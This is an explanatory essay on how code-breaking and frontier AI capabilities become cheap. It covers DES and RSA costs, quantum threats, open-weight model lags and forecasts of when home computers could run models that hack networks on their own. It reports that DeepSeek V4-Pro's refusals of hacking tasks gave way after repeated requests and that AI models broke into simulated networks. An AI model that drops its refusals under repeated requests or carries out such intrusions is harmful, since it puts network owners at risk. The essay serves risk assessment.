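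In January 1997 the security company RSA offered prizes for breaking messages with keys of various lengths. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the results. A 40-bit key lasted three and a half hours, a 48-bit key 13 days and a 56-bit key about nine months, although far more computers joined the later searches. In October 2001, after four years, volunteers had checked 60% of the possible 64-bit keys and were still searching.

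### From $20 million to a gaming card

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 million billion possible keys. In 1976, the US standards agency NBS had held a workshop on how to build a machine that could search them all, given expected advances in chips. In 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine would find a key in 12 hours on average. A correction in 1980 raised the estimate to $50 million and two days, according to Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*.

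Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would take three and a half hours to find a DES key. Lenstra and Verheul recount that after he presented it at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine at 85% of the price. Published costs may therefore lag well behind what intelligence agencies can do.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine in 1998 to refute official claims that breaking DES took months on a multimillion-dollar network. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a prize message in 56 hours. The average search at that speed takes 4.7 days, but this one was shorter because, by Clayton's figures, the machine had to search only a quarter of the keys. The project cost less than $250,000, most of which went on one-time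 research and design, according to Rambus. Lenstra and Verheul put the hardware cost at $130,000.

By 2006, code-breakers no longer had to design their own chips to break DES. *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA* (Kumar, Paar and colleagues, 2006) describes a machine with 120 cheap chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. It cost under $10,000 and took less than nine days on average to find a DES key. SciEngines reported that faster code and a higher clock speed had cut the average to 6.4 days by March 2007. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025) gives a rate of 16.5 billion DES keys a second for one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card that launched at $1,599. At that rate, the card would take about 25 days on average to find a key.

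The last column of the table shows the cost, in 2025 dollars, of enough machines to find one key a day, calculated by multiplying price by average search time in days. The prices are in the dollars of the time.

| Year | Machine | Price | Average time per key | Cost of a key-a-day capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman (estimate) | $20 million | 12 hours | $53 million |
| 1980 | The same, corrected | $50 million | 2 days | $390 million |
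| 1993 | Wiener (design) | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $325,000 |
| 1998 | EFF (built) | $130,000 | 4.7 days | $1.2 million |
| 1998 | Wiener, updated (design) | $1 million | 35 minutes | $48,000 |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA (built) | $10,000 | 8.7 days | $139,000 |
| 2025 | RTX 4090 (on sale) | $1,599 | 25 days | $40,000 |

In 1998 EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, said that a teenager might build a DES cracker for a science fair within five years. Five years was too soon, but the gaming card shows that the hardware did become cheap enough for an amateur.

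### Whether the cost followed the hardware trend

From 1980 to 2025 the cost in the last column fell by about 18% a year, so a dollar bought about 23% more key-searching each year. This growth is slower than the 31.3% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit speed per dollar, and far slower than Joy's 58%. Starting from the uncorrected 1977 estimate gives only 16% a year.

These rates are misleadingly low because the machines became less specialised. EFF's chips only tested DES keys, COPACOBANA's could also attack other ciphers, and NVIDIA designed the RTX 4090 for games. A custom chip made with 2025 technology would easily outperform the RTX 4090 at this task, though few people have a reason to pay for one.

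The early part of the record also looks better than it should because it relies on designs for machines that were never built. Lenstra and Verheul extended the 1980 estimate forward, assuming that performance doubled every 18 months. Their projection for 1993 was six hours on a $1 million machine, reasonably close to Wiener's three and a half, but the speed they projected for 1998 was 24 times that of the machine EFF built. They cite the explanation that the project was small, and that at its scale each doubling of the budget would have quadrupled the performance.

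Ordinary hardware makes a fairer comparison. Kumar and colleagues estimated that a $200 PC could test about 2 million keys a second in 2006. An RTX 4090 with $800 of other computer parts tests 16.5 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the number of keys tested per dollar grew about 1,100-fold, or 45% a year for 19 years. Home computers' 32-bit arithmetic performance grew at the same rate between 2000 and 2026. In both cases, much of the gain came from moving the work to graphics processors.

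Software can change the cost of breaking a code by as much as several years of new hardware. Curi Martínez and Ramele (2026), in *Renting the Cracking Machine*, ran a DES search on 37 rented servers and calculated that finding a key would cost $1.2 million on average. The price is high mostly because the code was slow and ran on the wrong kind of chip. Each server tested only 2.9 million keys a second, hardly more than the PC of 2006. They expect graphics processors to cut the price 10- to 100-fold. In *NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0*, slyexe (2025) recorded 157 billion DES-based password trials a second on a single card, more than nine times the rate Tezcan and Leander give. A password test isn't a full key search, but a search at that speed would take under three days on average. A forecaster using price-performance could have predicted that DES would become cheap to break, and roughly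 how cheap, but could easily have been wrong about the date by five or ten years.

### Key lengths that allow for Moore's law

Lenstra and Verheul turned the extrapolation into a rule for defenders. They assumed that DES had been safe enough for business until 1982, that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The shortest acceptable key for a given year is then

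bits = 56 + (year − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

The rule gives 70 bits for 2000 and 90 for 2026. The 20 extra bits allow for a millionfold rise in attackers' computing power, about 165,000-fold from better hardware and the rest from bigger budgets.

The hardware assumption was about eleven times too high, since home computers' 32-bit arithmetic rose only about 15,000-fold over that period. As a result, users' keys were three or four bits longer than necessary. Overestimating progress adds little extra computation for a defender, and official bodies have set much larger margins. Tezcan and Leander report that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends at least 112 bits, and 128 for keys in use after 2030. The French and German cybersecurity agencies already set a minimum of 128, according to Giry's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (2020).

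Adding 20 bits to a key multiplies the number of possible keys, and so the computing needed to try them all, by about a million. If attackers' computers become a million times faster, a user who moves from a 108-bit key to a 128-bit key is as safe as before. The longer key takes two and a half more bytes to store.

Stronger encryption need not be slower either. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, has keys of at least 128 bits, yet by Tezcan and Leander's figures an RTX 4090 tests AES keys about 60% faster than DES keys, because the design of AES suits modern hardware better. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key raises the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, which is about 40% more work. A million cards, each a million times faster than an RTX 4090, would need about 200 million years on average to find a 128-bit key.

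Switching to a longer key can't protect a message that an attacker has already recorded. Lenstra and Verheul therefore told users to choose a key for the last year in which the secret matters, so someone in 2000 who needed 20 years of secrecy should have used an 86-bit key instead of a 70-bit one.

Passwords are harder to lengthen than keys because people have to remember them. Nine random letters and digits give about 54 bits, slightly weaker than DES, and adding 20 bits would take three or four more random characters. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from bad passwords or badly designed systems rather than short keys.

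Users also have to replace their old equipment. Diffie (1998), by then an engineer at Joy's company, Sun, expected people to go on using DES for decades because they had invested so much in it. In January 2026 Google's security firm Mandiant was still finding an old DES-based Windows login protocol on its clients' networks. To push them to drop it, Mandiant published tables of precomputed results that let a tester recover keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. Google's computers had already done most of the work, and once the results of a large computation are published, other people can use them without paying to repeat it.

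### Better algorithms in the factoring records

For DES, nobody has published a method much faster than trying every key. RSA, a cipher that the company of the same name sold, is different. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can read the messages. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes a time roughly proportional to

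exp[1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)]

where *n* is the product. This grows much more slowly than doubling with every bit, so RSA keys have to be far longer. By this formula, offsetting a millionfold gain in hardware takes about 930 more bits on top of a 2,048-bit key, which roughly triples the user's work.

Public factoring records can be used to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster machines, because researchers reported the work in Mips Years, the computing one VAX 11/780 does in a year. Faster hardware finishes a Mips Year sooner but doesn't change how many a problem needs. A 429-bit number took about 5,000 in 1994, and a 512-bit number took under 10,000 in 1999. The second was about 30 times harder by the formula, yet it took at most twice the work. Better algorithms therefore contributed a factor of about 15 in five years, a doubling roughly every 16 months,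 while hardware on Joy's schedule contributed about 10. The formula exaggerates differences in difficulty somewhat, so the true factor for algorithms is probably lower. Lenstra and Verheul judged the two contributions about equal over 25 years and assumed that algorithms would keep halving the work every 18 months.

Later records suggest a much slower pace. Factoring a 768-bit number in 2009 took about 2,000 years of work by one processor core, and factoring an 829-bit number in 2020 took about 2,700. The second number was about six times harder to factor by the formula, so a year of one core's work achieved four or five times as much as a decade earlier, including any gain from faster cores. Lenstra and Verheul had recommended at least 1,881 bits for 2020, far more than the 829 bits factored that year.

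### Quantum computers and new mathematics

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve ciphers that protect much of the internet. Quantum computers use qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. With Shor's method, the work grows only as a modest power of the key length, so doubling the key length makes the attack perhaps eight times harder rather than vastly harder. Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their rule because it was unclear whether anyone could build one.

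Nobody had built a quantum computer large enough to break a 2,048-bit RSA key by late 2026, but estimates of the size required have fallen steeply. Researchers put it at 20 million qubits in 2019, and Craig Gidney of Google reduced that to under a million in 2025. In October 2026 the French company Alice & Bob calculated that 22,593 "cat qubits", whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, could break the key in three days, according to Ivezic's *Alice & Bob* (2026). The company sells this type of machine, and its count is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the qubits differ. Ivezic's *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) explains that Gidney's estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits, and that defects would raise the number. Most of the reductions came from theoretical improvements in attack methods and error correction, which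 a chart of computing power per dollar would not show.

Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to ciphers like AES than to public-key ciphers like RSA. The best known quantum search needs about the square root of the usual number of trials, so finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 trials.

A mathematical discovery can break a cipher with even less warning. Lenstra and Verheul cautioned that "a single bright idea" might be enough, and recalled that one had wiped out the popular knapsack ciphers in the 1980s. In 2022 two mathematicians in Belgium broke SIKE, a proposed replacement for RSA meant to resist quantum attack, in about an hour on a single processor core. Any PC from the previous decade could have done the calculation if someone had known how.

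Under the official minimums in force in 2026, AES is still considered sound, and RSA is considered adequate for now with keys of 2,000 to 3,000 bits. These minimums rest on decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut for breaking the codes. Those failures are good evidence of security but don't prove it, and AI that does original mathematics could find shortcuts faster than people have. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant public-key encryption in 2024. Because those methods are new, some web browsers combine one with an older method, so an attacker has to break both.

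## How quickly frontier AI reaches cheap hardware

At the rates measured for graphics processors, a dollar buys roughly 30% to 50% more computing each year, but the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about five or more each year. Models that individuals can run on a gaming card have matched the scores of the world's best models within about a year. Most of this progress comes from better algorithms and training, and a small part from cheaper chips.

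### Frontier scores on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the most capable AI models (the frontier) with the best that fit on one gaming graphics card. It found that an NVIDIA RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models (those anyone can download) that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, assuming users would compress each parameter to about 4 bits. It also set aside about 7 gigabytes for the text the model is processing and 2 for other software. On those assumptions, the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 holds a model with up to 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models that fit and another to frontier models, and measured the time gap between the lines.

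| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Consistent with this, the lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four tests without fixed questions.

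The figure of 40 billion parameters is also based on short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, average 20,000 tokens of output. The extra text would leave room in memory for only about 25 billion parameters.

Scores from 2026 suggest a lag near the top of the original range. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released that February scored 144.9. This falls between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, at 142.0, and OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, at 147.3, so the small model was 10 to 12 months behind. The margin of error also includes the score of GPT-5, which was released only six months before Alibaba's model.

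*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at a usable speed. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, and its memory bandwidth rose by about half, which makes models run faster but doesn't let larger ones fit. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from better models. By May 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model that took up only 15 gigabytes scored 46, so a gaming card could run a model almost as good as the laptop's best.

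Simple demonstrations can move to home computers even faster. The day after researchers showed that frontier models could read the raw parameters of another AI model, Willison (2026) reproduced one of their examples with a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop. This is weak evidence that a model of that size could do the harder examples.

### Open-weight models of any size

Larger open-weight models need a server with several data-centre chips, which an individual can rent. The lag is shorter when these models are included. According to Epoch AI, it averaged three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

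Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models take to match leading models halves with each period. They used different tests for each period, because models eventually get nearly everything right on old ones. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the leading models when AI agents became dependable. That drop is less than a halving, and three periods are too few to establish a trend.

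A similar extrapolation has already failed. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not trust this forecast, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December and found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

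Lags are longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity performance that closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier.

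The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, had found a similar gap that July. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

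### Why public tests understate the gap

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in mid-2026 were 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or by failing to remove them from its training data. They can also have it practise on tasks that closely resemble the test. The comparison is imperfect because the private tests also cover somewhat different skills, and their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score.

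People who use both kinds of model notice a gap that the test scores don't measure. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better tools Anthropic builds around Fable.

Measuring from release dates also understates the gap, because companies hold finished models back for safety testing. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training Mythos, its most capable model of early 2026, if that training ended in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume. Open models are therefore months further behind when the gap is measured from the end of training. Defenders can use this extra time if a company gives them early access.

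### The price of a fixed score

The time lag shows when a capability becomes available to download, but not what it costs to use. Developers quote prices per token, which can mislead because reasoning models write far more tokens than other models to answer the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from web pages archived between April 2024 and November 2025.

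They then fitted this equation to the results:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] + β₂ × t

Here s is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and t is the time in years. The term with s accounts for the higher price of better models. It rises more steeply near 100%, where each extra percentage point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of price at a fixed score. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

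Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any company can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Finally, they divided out the improvement in hardware. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to achieve a given score, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

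| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues made a small mistake when adjusting for hardware. They divided by 1.43, which assumes the cost of computing fell 30% a year, but Rahman, whom they cite, found that a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 raises the estimated contribution of better algorithms to 3.5-fold a year on the science test and 3.6-fold on the mathematics test.

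### How small a part cheaper chips play

With the corrected figure, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price on the science test is the product of three factors: 3.5 for better algorithms and training, 1.3 for cheaper chips, and about 1.15 for competition between sellers. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, cheaper chips account for about 16% of the fall. On the mathematics test they account for about 11%, because competition had a larger effect there.

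If a task costs $100 and its price falls 5.3-fold a year, it will cost $1 in less than three years. Cheaper chips alone would take almost 18 years to produce the same drop. The nine-month halving in image recognition amounts to about 2.5-fold a year, so the 5.3-fold rate for language models is high but not extraordinary.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because of how Gundlach and colleagues chose their models. When they included every open-weight model, the price of a fixed score on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. They argue that many developers aim for things the test doesn't measure, such as speed. Keeping only models that beat earlier ones makes sense for someone who wants the cheapest way to get a given result, but it also tends to make progress look faster. The rate also depends on the level of performance.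 The price of the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

The factor of 3.5 is also what remains after Gundlach and colleagues removed the other causes, so it includes more than new algorithms. It includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, and longer training. Epoch AI found that open-weight developers had increased the training data per active parameter 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A small model trained for longer is cheaper to run but more expensive to train. Cheap computing in the developer's data centre therefore helps make the user's computing cheaper, and the 16% does not include this effect.

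The price of a given level of performance has fallen (the access effect), but the cost of running the best-performing model at any given time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models that wrote longer answers. Someone with a fixed budget may therefore be unable to afford this year's best result, even though they can soon afford last year's.

### A network break-in for $168

Hacking is a good test of how much cheap AI can help an individual do something dangerous, because it needs almost no materials. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

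By December AISI had built a much harder network, called Zero Energy. Designers had planted weaknesses in the earlier simulations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no deliberate way in and a security design that experts had reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

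The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests when the company tested attempts to get round those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

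A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

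### When a home computer could do the same

Most people can already afford the $168 price, so the main obstacle is getting a model without safeguards. An open-weight model would remove that obstacle. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

The table gives dates by which someone might have the ability AISI measured, counting from December 2026. Each row assumes that a developer publishes the parameters and that OpenAI's lead is no harder to copy than earlier ones were. A home computer here means a PC with a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

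| Where the model runs | Assumption | Delay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Hacking lag of 6 to 7 months for open-weight models of any size | 6–7 months | June–July 2027 |
| Home computer | Epoch AI's 2025 lag of 6 to 12 months on general tests also holds for hacking | 6–12 months | June–December 2027 |
| Home computer | The 6 to 7 months above, then 18 months to fit the ability into a small model | 24–25 months | December 2028–January 2029 |
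| Home computer | The same, plus 6 to 12 months before the model does as well in practice as on tests | 30–37 months | June 2029–January 2030 |
| Home computer | No better algorithms, only cheaper memory | 44 years | About 2070 |

The earliest date for a home computer is unlikely, because a small model would have to match Astra no later than the best open model of any size is likely to. The end of 2027 is possible, but the lag in hacking has been two or three months longer than the lag in general performance, and public tests understate the gap. The most reasonable single guess is some time in 2028.

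The 18-month figure comes from a forecast by Ahmad Osman, a speaker at an engineering conference. He expected a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called that estimate conservative (AI Engineer, 2026).

The last row shows how slowly frontier AI would reach cheap hardware without better algorithms. This assumes that Astra is as large as Kimi K3, though OpenAI has not published Astra's size. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and takes up 1.42 terabytes (Dominguez, 2026, *Someone just ran a 2.78-trillion-parameter model on a laptop*), which is 44 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar grew by 9% a year. At that rate, a 44-fold gain would take 44 years.

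Renting hardware would give an individual the ability sooner than buying it. Three servers with eight H100s each have enough memory for a model the size of Kimi K3. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, they would cost about $66 an hour, or $350 for an attack as long as Astra's quickest. Paying a company that hosts the model could cost much less. By AISI's figures, a full-length attempt on its earlier network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

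Open-weight models can already do some damaging work. Security fixes for the Firefox browser are public for a short time before users receive them. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out how to attack six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### Other forecasts

In the June 2026 essay *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder forecast when an ordinary laptop would run a model as capable as Fable 5. Pateder started from a four-month lag for open-weight models and assumed that laptops would not improve, which makes the forecast cautious about hardware. The forecast dates are for matching Fable 5's test scores, and Pateder expected equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. A similar delay of roughly three years for Astra would end in late 2029, about a year later than Osman's forecast implies. Part of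 the difference is that Pateder included laptops costing as little as $1,000, while Osman had a powerful gaming card in mind.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* is more optimistic but less reliable. It describes the rise in the laptop's score from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and predicts a score of about 75 by May 2027. That doubling time would give a score of 102, but the index stops at 100, so scores can't keep doubling. A model that scores 40 also isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

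All these forecasts assume that the next advance will spread as quickly as the last. AISI cautioned against that assumption in July. Its estimate of four to seven months covered closed models released up to February 2026, and AISI said it could not predict from this estimate whether open models would match the much larger jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What could lengthen the delay

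Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and they or their government could decide to stop. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three outcomes plausible for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos: open release, release to selected companies first, and complete secrecy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in support of open-source AI, but ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* debates whether that commitment will last.

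In Raschka's figures, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, users would probably lose less than three months of progress on general tests. The loss in hacking ability could be larger, and American companies might also hold back a model they considered dangerous. If every developer did so, home computers would get that ability only through theft or a leak, neither of which can be dated from trends.

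The Chinese developers might also fall further behind. Anthropic argues that they stay close by using loopholes in US export controls and by training on the answers of American models, which is known as distillation. If so, closing both routes would widen the gap. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in the argument, but distillation is a well-known way to improve a small model, and chips are scarcer in China.

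Memory requirements could delay home use even if someone publishes a suitable model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. This design makes a model cheap to run in a data centre, where many customers share the memory, but a home user needs enough memory to hold all the parameters. Hosting companies' prices can therefore fall faster than the cost of running the same model at home.

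A computer can run a model that doesn't fit in its memory, but only very slowly. Dominguez describes a project that ran all of Kimi K3 on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, at less than one token a second. At one token a second, an attack that required the model to write 10 million tokens would take about four months. At 50 tokens a second, which a good laptop can reach with a model that fits, it would take a little over two days.

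Higher memory prices would have a smaller effect. Suppose the shortage doubles the price home users pay per gigabyte, and better algorithms reduce the memory a model needs as fast as they reduce its running cost, about 3.5-fold a year. The higher price would then delay home use by a little under seven months. If memory needs took twice as long to fall by the same factor, the delay would be about 13 months.
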